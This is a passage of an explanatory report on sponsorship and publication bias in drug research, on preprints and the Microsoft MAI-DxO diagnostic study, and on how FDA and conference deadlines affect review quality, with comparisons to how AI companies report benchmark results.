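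Unpublished trials explain more of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom had data on 77 of them, and adding each one once reduced the effect by 20%. Many others must have existed, since her data included results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If companies and others had run four trials for every unpublished one she could see, the effect would fall by about half. If they had run four for every trial in her whole sample, it would fall by about 90%.

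The 90% figure is fragile because each known unpublished trial has to represent many trials that nobody has seen. Oostrom presents it as a rough calculation. Selective publication is probably the largest single cause of the effect in psychiatric drugs, but nobody knows how much of the effect comes from other causes.

### When competitors pay

Comparing industry-funded trials with all other trials can hide sponsorship bias if rival companies are each funding trials that favor their own drug. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different kind of drug. The test drug was the newer statin, or the only statin if the trial had just one. Industry-funded trials as a group did not clearly differ from the rest in how often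 they favored the test drug.

The result was different when the analysis covered only the 95 industry-funded trials and compared them by which company had paid. The odds of a result favoring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker had funded the trial. If 20% of the other industry-funded trials favored the test drug, this odds ratio would imply about 83% for trials that its maker funded, which is about four times the rate, not 20 times. The estimate is also very imprecise. With the same 20% starting point, plausible values would range from 52% to 96%.

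Oostrom similarly found that sponsorship raised a drug's apparent advantage by 39% in comparisons that included independent trials, but by 83% when she compared only trials that companies had funded. Unlike independent researchers, who have no particular reason to favor either drug, a competitor has a reason to make the other company's drug look bad.

### Where the effect is weak or absent

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found that, overall, commercially funded trials did not report significantly larger treatment benefits than others. It compared the size of the effects, which is a finer measure than whether a trial's result was favorable.

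Nejstgaard and colleagues did find a difference when they separated the studies by what each had assessed. Studies that looked only at who had funded the trials found no exaggeration. Those that rated the risk that the funder had influenced the trial found that high-risk trials exaggerated benefits by 12% on average, with a margin of error from 3% to 21%. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance but want other researchers to confirm the result. It fits the idea that control over the design, analysis and reporting matters more than money alone. It would also mean that a company can fund research without biasing it if it stays out of those decisions.

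Trials of baby formula mostly did not show this effect. Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013), in *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, reviewed 67 trials of formula with added bacteria or with fibers that feed them. The funder made no significant difference to most clinical outcomes or to the trials' overall conclusions, although it did to conclusions about weight gain. But only 11 of the trials had declared independent funding, so the review could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Cochrane found.

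*Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014) lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research, of which five found a significant sponsorship effect and six did not. In five of those six, industry-funded work still had a higher share of positive outcomes, by 2 to 14 percentage points, so ten of the 11 studies lean the same way. The exception, on head and neck cancer, deserves more weight than a simple count would give it because it was one of only two that had searched the literature systematically.

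Laboratory research suggests that the direction of the bias depends on what the company has to gain. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent researchers reported larger benefits in animal studies than industry-sponsored researchers did. It suggests that companies have less reason to publish flattering animal results, because their profits depend on trials in people.

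Some drugs treat anemia in cancer patients by copying the hormone erythropoietin. Scientists wanted to know whether these drugs might also help tumors grow, which would have threatened sales. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes an analysis in which 32 of 34 independently funded studies found that the hormone triggered cell signals that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers whom the manufacturers funded or employed reported such signals. The numbers are small and the experiments may have differed, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference.

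### Well-documented trials with closed data

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. Industry had helped to fund 409 of them, and 364 of those (89%) reached a conclusion that favored the sponsor's product.

That figure is a poor measure of bias. Researchers are more likely to cite a trial that introduces a successful treatment than one that fails, so a list of highly cited trials will contain mostly successes, whoever funded them. Publicity may add to this imbalance if news coverage itself raises citations, as the 1978 newspaper strike suggested. The study's comparison of what different funders let outsiders see is more useful for judging bias.

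| What was available | Funded only by industry | All other trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 92% | 72% |
| Statistical analysis plan | 86% | 62% |
| Data already open to others | 0.3% | 5% |

Industry trials were better documented, yet only one of the 303 funded solely by industry had data already open to other researchers. Company employees did all the analysis in 37% of these trials, compared with 4% of the rest. Independent researchers did not do well at sharing data either, and only 3 of the 600 trials had both data and analysis code open to others. But when a company publishes a careful protocol and withholds the data, outsiders cannot check its numbers, even if they have reason to trust its methods. In 45 of the trials, the authors said they would share data only after regulators had approved the product, by which time many decisions that depend on the data have already been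 made.

### Good news comes out sooner

Publication timing can mislead readers even if every trial is eventually published, because favorable results tend to come out sooner than unfavorable ones. This is called time-lag bias. Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?*, updated in 2024, combines 204 reports that followed 165,135 trials. Trials with positive results took an average of 2 years to reach a journal, compared with 2.6 years for trials with negative or null results.

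A gap of about seven months may not sound like much. But anyone who reviews the evidence on a new drug during that gap will find more of the successes than of the failures, and may recommend the drug on that basis. The larger problem is that 47% of the trials never reached a journal at all, and positive trials had almost three times the odds of publication. (Some of the missing trials had posted results in public registries, which the review did not count.)

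These figures cover trials with all kinds of funders, so companies are not the only ones who are slow to publish bad results. Researchers lose interest in disappointing projects, and some expect journals to reject the papers. However, company trials were published more slowly than others and were less likely to be published at all. Oostrom also found that a good result improved a trial's chance of publication much more when the drug's maker was involved. Selective publication by companies would produce this pattern, although the pattern does not show how they chose which trials to publish.

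*Negative pressure wound therapy* (Peinemann, McGauran and colleagues, 2008) is a German review of a wound treatment that uses a vacuum pump attached to a foam dressing. One manufacturer, Kinetic Concepts, had sponsored most of the trials. The review found 19 trials that had finished or stopped early, ten of which had been published as full papers. Anyone judging the treatment from those papers would have seen results for only 30% of the patients, because the unpublished trials tended to be larger.

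The company readily told Peinemann and his colleagues which trials existed and how they had worked, but the reviewers could not get the results. The company blamed most of the early stops on slow enrollment, patients dropping out, changes in medical practice and design flaws, all common problems. The reviewers could not tell whether the missing results would have changed their conclusion. They postponed their report by two months to include the largest trial, which was about to be published, but a reviewer with a fixed deadline may not be able to wait.

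### Planned publication

Companies often decide years ahead which papers, conference talks and review articles about a drug should appear, and when, a practice called publication planning. Much of what outsiders know about its worst forms comes from internal documents disclosed in lawsuits.

Fugh-Berman describes several cases, including that of Prempro, Wyeth's hormone treatment for menopause. Wyeth's paid speakers had promoted such hormones as protection against heart disease and dementia. The Women's Health Initiative, a large trial funded by the US government, then found that the risks outweighed the benefits. A 2005 document from DesignWrite, a firm that ghostwrote articles for Wyeth, outlines a paper that would call the trial flawed and argue that younger women might still benefit. The argument about age might still have been right, but readers of the finished article could not have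 known that Wyeth and its writers had settled on the argument before the article was written.

Parke-Davis made Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, and wanted doctors to also prescribe it for pain and bipolar disorder. US regulators had not approved those uses, so the company could not legally advertise them. It adopted a "publication strategy" to spread favorable information through medical journals. Researchers later compared the company's internal reports on the drug with its published papers. Akl and Khamis note that for 3 of 10 trials, the published version listed fewer patients entering the trial than the internal report did.

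GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 plea agreement with the US government describes articles in which hired writers claimed that the antidepressant Paxil worked in adolescents. The trial they cited had failed on its primary and secondary outcomes. The company paid $3 billion to settle this and other allegations.

Lawyers obtain documents like these by suing companies suspected of wrongdoing, so the cases cannot show how the industry usually behaves. Some planning is also unavoidable, because a trial that takes years and involves hundreds of doctors needs agreement on who will write what. *Good Practice for Conference Abstracts and Presentations* (Foster, Wager and colleagues, 2019), written by people who work or have worked for drug companies and their communications agencies, recommends settling authorship at the start, giving authors the study data they need and keeping sales and marketing staff from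 presenting results on the authors' behalf. The problem in the lawsuit cases was that the company chose the message first and then looked for, or misreported, the evidence. Whether the scientists could have stopped this depended partly on who held the contractual right to publish.

### Announcing results before the data

Many drug results first become public at a medical conference or in a press release. Foster and colleagues point out that conference committees choose abstracts for their interest and suitability, without full peer review, and that hardly anyone reviews the posters and talks that follow. Fewer than half of conference abstracts later become full papers. Fugh-Berman argues that companies can exploit this by publicizing promising early results on a poster and never publishing a disappointing final analysis. Scientists who saw the poster may still believe the drug works.

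A topline announcement can come even earlier. The company issues a press release with a study's headline finding, such as that the drug met its main goal, and leaves the full data for a later conference or paper. This practice has a legitimate reason, since a trial result can move a company's share price and it would be unfair for some investors to hear it before others. But reporters have no paper to compare with the release yet, so they cannot detect the kind of exaggeration that the Cardiff group measured on the day of the announcement.

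Readers may have trouble tracing the finished research that a company describes in a press release. Kuriya, Schneid and Bell (2008), in *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research*, collected the releases that ten of the largest drug companies issued in 2005. Of the 235 about original research, 59% reported results from a scientific meeting, and 21% did not make clear where the data came from.

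When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter that explains why. For many years the agency kept these letters secret, so the public knew only what the company chose to announce. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the agency, and his colleagues had access to the letters, and in 2015 they published a comparison of 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases.

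The FDA's rejection letters contained 687 separate statements about what was wrong, and the drugmakers' press releases matched 93 of them (14%), according to Brennan (2017) in *FDA Transparency*. The rate was about the same for statements on whether the drug worked (16%) and whether it was safe (15%). Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* reports that about a fifth of the releases had nothing in common with the letter.

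The 14% figure is a little unfair to the companies, since a short press release isn't expected to repeat every point in a long technical letter. The omissions of major points are more damaging. In 32 letters the agency asked for a new trial, which can delay a drug for years, but only 59% of the related releases mentioned the request. In seven letters the agency raised concerns about more deaths among patients taking the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its release.

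RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported at the time that Lurie saw three possible remedies. Companies could publish the letters, they could write more accurate press releases, or the agency could publish the letters itself, which he thought would probably require new regulations. In July 2025 the agency released more than 200 letters about drugs that it had later approved. In September it added letters about unapproved drugs and said it would publish new ones promptly. Companies now have a good reason to describe rejections accurately, because they have to expect investors and reporters to read the letters. Only a repeat of Lurie's comparison could show whether announcements have improved.

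### Trial registration and what it changed

Registration is meant to prevent selective publication by making a trial public before anyone knows the result. Researchers enter the trial in an open database, usually with its design and the outcomes they plan to measure. Others can then see that the trial existed even if it never appears in a journal, and can check whether a published paper reports a different main outcome from the one registered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* also mentions closer scrutiny of trial designs as a hoped-for benefit.

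A 1997 law required a national trial registry in the United States, but journal editors gave researchers a strong reason to use one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish trials that began in or after July 2005 only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. The threat was powerful because companies need papers in good journals to persuade doctors. The editors were using their control over publication to improve rigor, whereas journals had used it under the Ingelfinger rule mostly to control publicity.

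A 2007 US law went further and required the sponsors of certain trials to post their results in the registry, generally within a year of completion. The European Union has a similar requirement. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, notes that these laws cover only some kinds of trials and do not require a journal article. US enforcement has also been weak. A 2020 investigation put compliance below 50% and found that the government had never imposed a fine, though TranspariMED reports that compliance has risen in recent years.

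Registration seems to have reduced sponsorship bias. Oostrom found that sponsorship had a significantly smaller effect on a drug's apparent benefit after the editors' 2005 registration rule than before it. The effect was also smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones, though that evidence was weaker. Both findings fit her conclusion that companies had been leaving their failures unpublished.

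We cannot tell precisely how much of the decline was due to the editors' registration rule. The 2007 law came soon afterward, attitudes toward hiding trials were hardening at the same time, and the decline was gradual and continued after the law passed. Researchers who choose to register a trial may also be more careful in other ways, so registered trials could look better even if registration itself had no effect.

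Registration has not brought all results into the open, since the 47% of trials are still missing from journals. Its surest benefit is that outsiders can now count the missing trials. Oostrom could estimate how many trials her published sample was drawn from only because a registry listed trials that had never reported results.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

AI developers have much the same incentives as drug makers because they also test the products they sell. A launch-day chart that shows a company's model ahead of its competitors is more like the statin trials than like a placebo trial, because the company paying for the comparison sells one of the products. Bero and Oostrom found the largest effects in comparisons of this kind.

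Applying the medical figures directly to AI would be a mistake. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 describes randomized trials that regulators oversee and usually go through peer review. An AI company's own report has neither safeguard, which suggests a larger bias. But others can often test the company's claims much sooner, which may discourage it from exaggerating.

Selective reporting is easier in AI than in drug research because tests cost so little. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so even a large company can run only a few for each drug, and hundreds of patients and doctors know about each one. An AI team can run a model on a benchmark many times in a week, changing the instructions or the number of attempts, and publish the best score. No public registry lists the tests an AI company planned, so outsiders cannot work out how many it left out.

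Drug companies have to give regulators detailed results before they can sell a new drug, and researchers can later use those files to find what the journals missed. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) compared the trial outcomes in approved drug applications with those in the published versions. No agency holds a comparable set of complete test results for AI models, so nobody could repeat that study, or Lurie's, on a model launch.

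The outcomes that AI companies measure are also less standardized than those in drug trials. In Oostrom's data, 85% of the antidepressant results used the same depression scale, and the usual measure was the share of patients whose score had fallen by half after about eight weeks. A company that reported a different scale or week would have had to justify the choice. AI benchmarks are replaced quickly, and developers have more freedom to choose the ones on which their model does well. A standard outcome is not always a good one, however. Almost all the statin trials measured cholesterol or other indirect signs of health, and very few counted heart attacks or deaths.

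The main advantage AI research has over medicine is that outsiders can retest a released model quickly. The median drug trial takes 4.8 years from its first patient to publication, and a second trial would take years more. A researcher with access to an AI model can often repeat a benchmark within days. This should limit how long a false claim about a released model goes uncorrected, and it gives companies that expect retests a reason to be careful. Retesting offers much less protection when the claim concerns an unreleased model, a training method or a test that the company keeps private.

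Delays may do more harm in AI than in medicine, however. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so publishing a bad result seven months later affects only a small part of the time it is in use. A company may replace an AI model within months. If it holds back an unfavorable study for as long as the average lag in medicine, many customers will have moved on to the next model before they can use the findings.

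Researchers could measure sponsorship bias in AI with a version of Oostrom's method. Companies often publish competitors' scores next to their own, so two companies will sometimes report results for the same pair of models on the same benchmark. If each model does better against the other in its own company's report than in the competitor's report, the difference would estimate the bias, even if nobody knew which scores were right. Like Oostrom's published sample, this comparison would miss tests that neither company reported.

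## Preprints: speed, attention and later correction

AI companies usually post their preprints on arXiv, a free server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Readers get the work much sooner than they would from a journal, but no reviewer has checked it. The harm to readers from this lack of review depends on how much papers change before publication and on whether people who heard about the first version hear about the second.

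### How often the conclusions change

Medical researchers posted many preprints during the COVID-19 pandemic, and other researchers later compared them with the journal articles. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 trial preprints from 2021, of which 119 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In 65 of the 119 pairs (55%), the two versions differed in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

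Studies from the first months of the pandemic changed more. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* examined 139 studies that had either a preprint and a published article or several versions of the preprint. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24% of them. In 21%, the estimated effect changed by at least 10% or crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample included observational studies as well as randomized trials, which may explain part of the difference. About a third of the changes in results came with a change in sample size, so some authors were probably adding data rather than correcting errors.

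For drug trials, *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* found mostly trivial differences in treatment effect size, although one trial's effect changed direction. The pandemic may make preprints look less stable than they usually are. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* found that conclusions changed in 17% of COVID-19 abstracts and 7% of others, and most of those changes left the paper's message intact.

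These figures don't establish that preprints are reliable, because comparing two versions of a paper measures only what changed, and a serious flaw can go uncorrected in review. The figures would be the same whether authors made few mistakes or reviewers missed most of them.

The comparisons also leave out every preprint that never reached a journal. In the 2021 sample, 33 of the 152 trials had not. Some authors may have moved on to other work, and some may have given up after reviewers found a fatal error. The rate of changed conclusions could therefore be much higher than the two in 119 found among published trials. If review would have changed all 33 remaining conclusions, the rate for the full sample would be 35 in 152, or 23%. If it would have changed none, the rate would be about 1%.

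This gap would be worse for company AI research, because many launch-day reports never go to a journal or conference. An outsider could count how many of a company's arXiv papers later appear at a conference, but that would not give the share of its research that reviewers have checked, because the total would also have to include blog posts, system cards and unreleased work, such as the papers DeepMind reportedly held back.

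### What news stories say about review

Readers can allow for the lack of peer review only if the news story mentions it. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (Fleerackers, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2021) examined news stories about preprints from the early months of the pandemic. Only about half indicated that the findings were uncertain, for example by calling the study a preprint, unreviewed or preliminary. Outlets were much more likely to call the work simply "research".

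Unreviewed findings can also enter the reviewed literature through citations. The BMJ, The Lancet, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine let authors cite preprints in their reference lists, according to *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*. A reader who trusts the journal may not notice that a claim in an article rests on an unreviewed paper.

### Separating promotion from quality

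Machine learning researchers often post a paper on arXiv before submitting it to a conference. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote the papers they judge, but they can come across the preprint and see a famous name on it. Early posting could therefore help well-known authors get their papers accepted.

Comparing acceptance rates would not show whether early posting helps a paper get accepted, since authors may be quicker to post their best work. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to account for this difference in quality using submissions from 2018 to 2022 to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. They adjusted for topic and authors, and used later citations as a stand-in for quality. Suppose a conference accepted early-posted papers 10 percentage points more often, and differences in quality, as estimated from later citations, explained 7 of those points. Roughly speaking,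 the researchers would attribute the other 3 to early posting.

Elazar and his colleagues found that early posting may have a small effect on acceptance. Any effect did not differ significantly by the authors' citation counts or the rank of their institution, which is some reassurance that early posting does not especially favor famous labs. The study's weak point is that it uses citations to account for a paper's quality. If early posting itself brings a paper more citations, as newspaper coverage seems to have done in 1978, the method will count some of that publicity as quality and underestimate the effect on acceptance.

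Social media's effect on citations is also hard to isolate. In *Tweets to Citations*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared more than 8,000 machine-learning papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts with other papers matched on nine characteristics. The shared papers had two to three times the median citations. But matching on recorded characteristics cannot account for whatever made the account owners choose one paper over another. The accounts became popular by picking papers that other researchers would want to read, so those papers might have received more citations even if the accounts had not shared them.

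*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment on whether tweeting about a paper increases its citations. Eleven scientists with large Twitter followings repeatedly picked five papers from the same journal and month, tweeted one chosen at random and left the other four alone. Downloads of the tweeted papers jumped at first, but after three years those papers had only 7% to 12% more citations than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

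The randomized result is more convincing than the matched one, and it suggests that much of the large gap in machine learning comes from which papers the accounts chose. But the experiment covered life sciences, where researchers have other ways to keep up with new work. Machine-learning researchers have far more papers than they can read and may depend more on social media to choose among them, so promotion could matter more in their field.

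### Microsoft's diagnostic system before and after publication

On June 30, 2025, Microsoft announced that its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very hard medical cases. The company's blog post, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), called this "more than four times higher" than the rate for experienced physicians. A preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), gave the details.

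The 304 cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine, which picks them for their difficulty and teaching value. The system or physician saw two or three sentences about a patient and then asked questions or ordered tests. One language model with the full case file supplied the answers, and another graded the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO has a single language model play five roles, including a doctor who ranks the most likely diagnoses and one who argues against them.

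Microsoft also recruited 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, and tested them on the 56 most recent cases. They got 20% right. The researchers had told them not to use search engines, AI tools or any other outside resource. The rule made sense because the cases and their answers are online, but it also deprived the physicians of help they would normally have, as Nori and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint.

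Science published the study on October 22, 2026. The figures for the later version in this table come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | Preprint, 2025 | Science, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on the journal's cases | 80% at low cost, 85.5% at most | 83%, or 81% for a cost-optimized version |
| Physicians without references | 20% | 22% |
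| Physicians with textbooks and online references | No test | 36% |
| MAI-DxO's top score as a multiple of the physicians' | 4.3 | 3.8 without references, 2.3 with them |
| More typical emergency cases | No test | MAI-DxO 80%, physicians 47% |
| Specialists or teams in the comparison | None | None |

The physicians' score without references hardly changed, so the original measurement seems to have been sound, but the comparison Microsoft based on it was flawed. When physicians could look things up, their score rose by 14 points and the system's advantage fell from about four times to 2.3 times. The system's drop from 85.5% to 83% is less informative, since the two scores may come from different settings and different underlying models.

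The emergency cases address another weakness. As noted in the preprint, its cases were all rare or complex, so they didn't show how MAI-DxO would do with ordinary patients. On the emergency set, it was still ahead by a factor of 1.7. Neither version tested specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, and neither involved real patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

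The "four times" figure mostly reflected the performance of OpenAI's o3 model rather than Microsoft's system. In the preprint, o3 alone scored 78.6%, already almost four times the physicians' score. Adding the standard version of MAI-DxO cut the cost of tests by 40%, but raised the score only to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain. A more expensive version that combined several runs reached 85.5%, which was a significant gain. The Science data also suggest that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed in Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian article, *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*.

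The second version, published sixteen months after the first, therefore added a fairer test of physicians and a more ordinary set of cases. The Korean article *"Better Than Doctors"* (Park, 2026) reports that Microsoft will also share its evaluation code with researchers. Peer review may not explain all of these changes, because the preprint had already named the main weaknesses and Microsoft may have planned the extra tests before any reviewer asked for them.

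By then the first comparison had been circulating for more than a year. In July 2025, the headline of Mikhail (2025), *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, in Fortune, described the tool in substance as four times more accurate. Hospital managers could read the same ratio in Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*, which also quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calling the result "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence". In June 2026, four months before the Science paper, the headline of Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) still compared that score with the physicians' 20%, though it added "under benchmark conditions".

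The October coverage mostly used the new figures. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. Park's story gave both comparisons but put the larger one, 3.7 times, near the top. Neither these stories nor EconoTimes mentioned the 2025 preprint, so a reader who remembered "four times" would not have learned that a fairer test had nearly halved that figure. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that newspapers also rarely returned to refuted medical findings.

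Microsoft's second announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), had a bolder title than the first, although the system's lead over physicians had shrunk from about 65 percentage points to 47.

### The case for posting early

Preprints give authors a public date for their result. This matters most to small teams, who could otherwise lose credit to a rival whose reviewers were faster. Companies also care about being first, partly because it helps them attract customers and staff.

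Posting early also lets critics respond sooner. In *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, The Stack asked whether the 2025 test was about "finding zebras, not recognising horses" (zebras are medical slang for rare diseases). The emergency cases in the Science version partly address that question. Nobody outside Microsoft can say whether such criticism prompted the new test, but critics could not have raised this concern publicly if the company had withheld the study until October 2026.

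Anyone can read an arXiv paper without a subscription, and this one included the grading rules, the instructions for the basic models and a frank section on limitations. A hospital considering the system in 2025 could have found the ban on references there. Waiting for the Science paper would also have had a drawback, because by the time it appeared, o3 was out of date and the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

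All of these benefits come from posting the paper, which a company can do without building a publicity campaign around its most flattering comparison. Microsoft could have released the benchmark and the system's scores in June 2025 and held back the "four times" claim until physicians had taken the test with references. The physicians in the preprint spent about 150 hours on their cases in total. A second round with textbooks would have taken longer per case but would probably have delayed the claim by weeks or months, not sixteen months.

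## Deadlines: drug approvals, conferences and model launches

A launch date gives a company's researchers a deadline. Deadlines might make their work worse, but comparing rushed studies with unhurried ones can't show whether they do, because the two usually differ in other ways too. The US Congress created something closer to an experiment in 1992 by setting deadlines for the FDA's reviews of new drugs.

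### The FDA's review clock

Until then the agency could take as long as it wanted to review an application. Under the new law, drug makers paid fees that funded more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which clearly improve on existing treatments or treat conditions that have no good treatment. Other drugs got 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. But once a drug had passed its deadline, reviewers had much less reason to hurry.

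In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than drugs it had approved at other times.

The FDA objected at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the study's numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, pointed out that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter conceded that the agency had found mistakes, but said the FDA's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of the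 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others.

The correction addressed the errors in the data but not Throckmorton's objection to the comparison itself. If most approvals come just before the deadline, the remaining drugs are unusual. Some were probably easy cases that reviewers finished early, and others ran past the deadline and got months of extra scrutiny. Either kind could be safer than average.

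A longer study partly answered this objection. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) began by examining when the FDA had approved 1,034 new drugs since 1950. Before 1992, approvals did not cluster at six, 10 or 12 months of review. Afterward, approvals of priority drugs surged around the sixth month. For standard drugs, the surge came in the twelfth month and then moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline, a shift that is hard to explain without the deadline's influence.

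They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on a drug label) were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. At those ratios, if 5% of the other drugs later got a new warning, about 15% of the near-deadline drugs would get one. If 2% of the others were withdrawn, about 12% of the near-deadline drugs would be. Makers also discontinued some doses or forms of the near-deadline drugs somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

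Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before any deadline existed, and got similar results. This comparison is more convincing than the first because it doesn't depend on the unusual group of drugs approved early or late, but it still can't rule out the effects of other changes after 1992, such as the larger staff. Based on the FDA's advisory committee records, the researchers suspected that deadlines cut short the final discussions about labels and risks. If so, the drugs may have deserved approval but been given the wrong instructions.

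FDA staff later reached the opposite conclusion. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues used an internal agency database of 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onward and launched before 2010. By July 2016, 30 of the drugs had received new boxed warnings and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Neither outcome was associated with when in the review period the FDA approved the drug. RAPS noted that the authors include the director of the FDA office that monitors the safety of marketed drugs. The agency was in effect evaluating its own reviews, though it had better records than anyone outside.

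Eleven withdrawals are too few to test Carpenter's largest result, but the thirty warnings are more informative. By a rough calculation, if half of the 219 drugs had been approved just before a deadline and the true odds ratio were 3.27, a study of this size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real effect may therefore be smaller than Carpenter estimated, or concentrated in the years before 1997. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but the evidence that they made those drugs less safe is suggestive and disputed.

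### The December rush

Drug regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that almost 19% of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with an average of about 7% in each of the other months. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

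Cohen and his colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending reviews before a break. An official quota would not explain the pattern, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease. The American estimate is only borderline significant, while the European one has stronger statistical support. Reported adverse effects per December drug also rose by about 10% when December's share of the year's approvals rose by 9 percentage points.

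A popular drug collects more reports of harm because more people take it, but adjusting for market size in the American data did not remove the effect. Companies might also have timed their riskiest applications for when reviewers were busiest, so Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American drug would have been approved if its review had run on schedule. Drugs due for approval in December were no more dangerous than the rest. The extra harm appeared only among drugs that the FDA did approve in December, which suggests that the cause lay in the review rather than the application.

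The researchers estimate that hasty approvals cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. Even the lower figure assumes that the drug caused every death in the excess reports, but a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug. They also acknowledge that they could not measure benefits. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hasty approval might help more patients than it harms, although that would be an argument for lower standards all year.

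They suggest that an agency could either cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months or put drugs approved in a rush into a "holding tank" and check them again in January before they go on sale.

### Conference deadlines

Machine-learning researchers organize much of their year around a few conference deadlines, and the number of new AI preprints rises and falls with the conference calendar. *A Green(er) World for A.I* (2023) compared monthly energy use on an MIT computing cluster in 2020 and 2021 with the number of conference deadlines, and found that use rose ahead of the busiest months. The comparison was exploratory and covered one cluster over two unusual years. It suggests that researchers run or repeat many experiments shortly before they submit, which leaves little time to investigate a strange result, but it doesn't show that they make more mistakes.

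The closest thing to a test of late work uses submission times. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) examined 28,086 papers submitted to the conference ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Reviewers accepted 44.0% of papers submitted at least a week early and about 43% of those submitted at the last minute. The overall rate was 38.9%, so the papers in between must have done worse than either group. The researchers say that timing "strongly affects outcomes", but they found a correlation of only about 0.05 between timing and acceptance, which would explain about 0.25% of the variation.

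Reviewers disagreed more about last-minute papers, and the researchers suspect that those papers were less finished. They may be right, but submission time is a poor measure of haste, since a careful team may finish weeks ahead and keep polishing until the last hour. Acceptance is also a weak measure of rigor.

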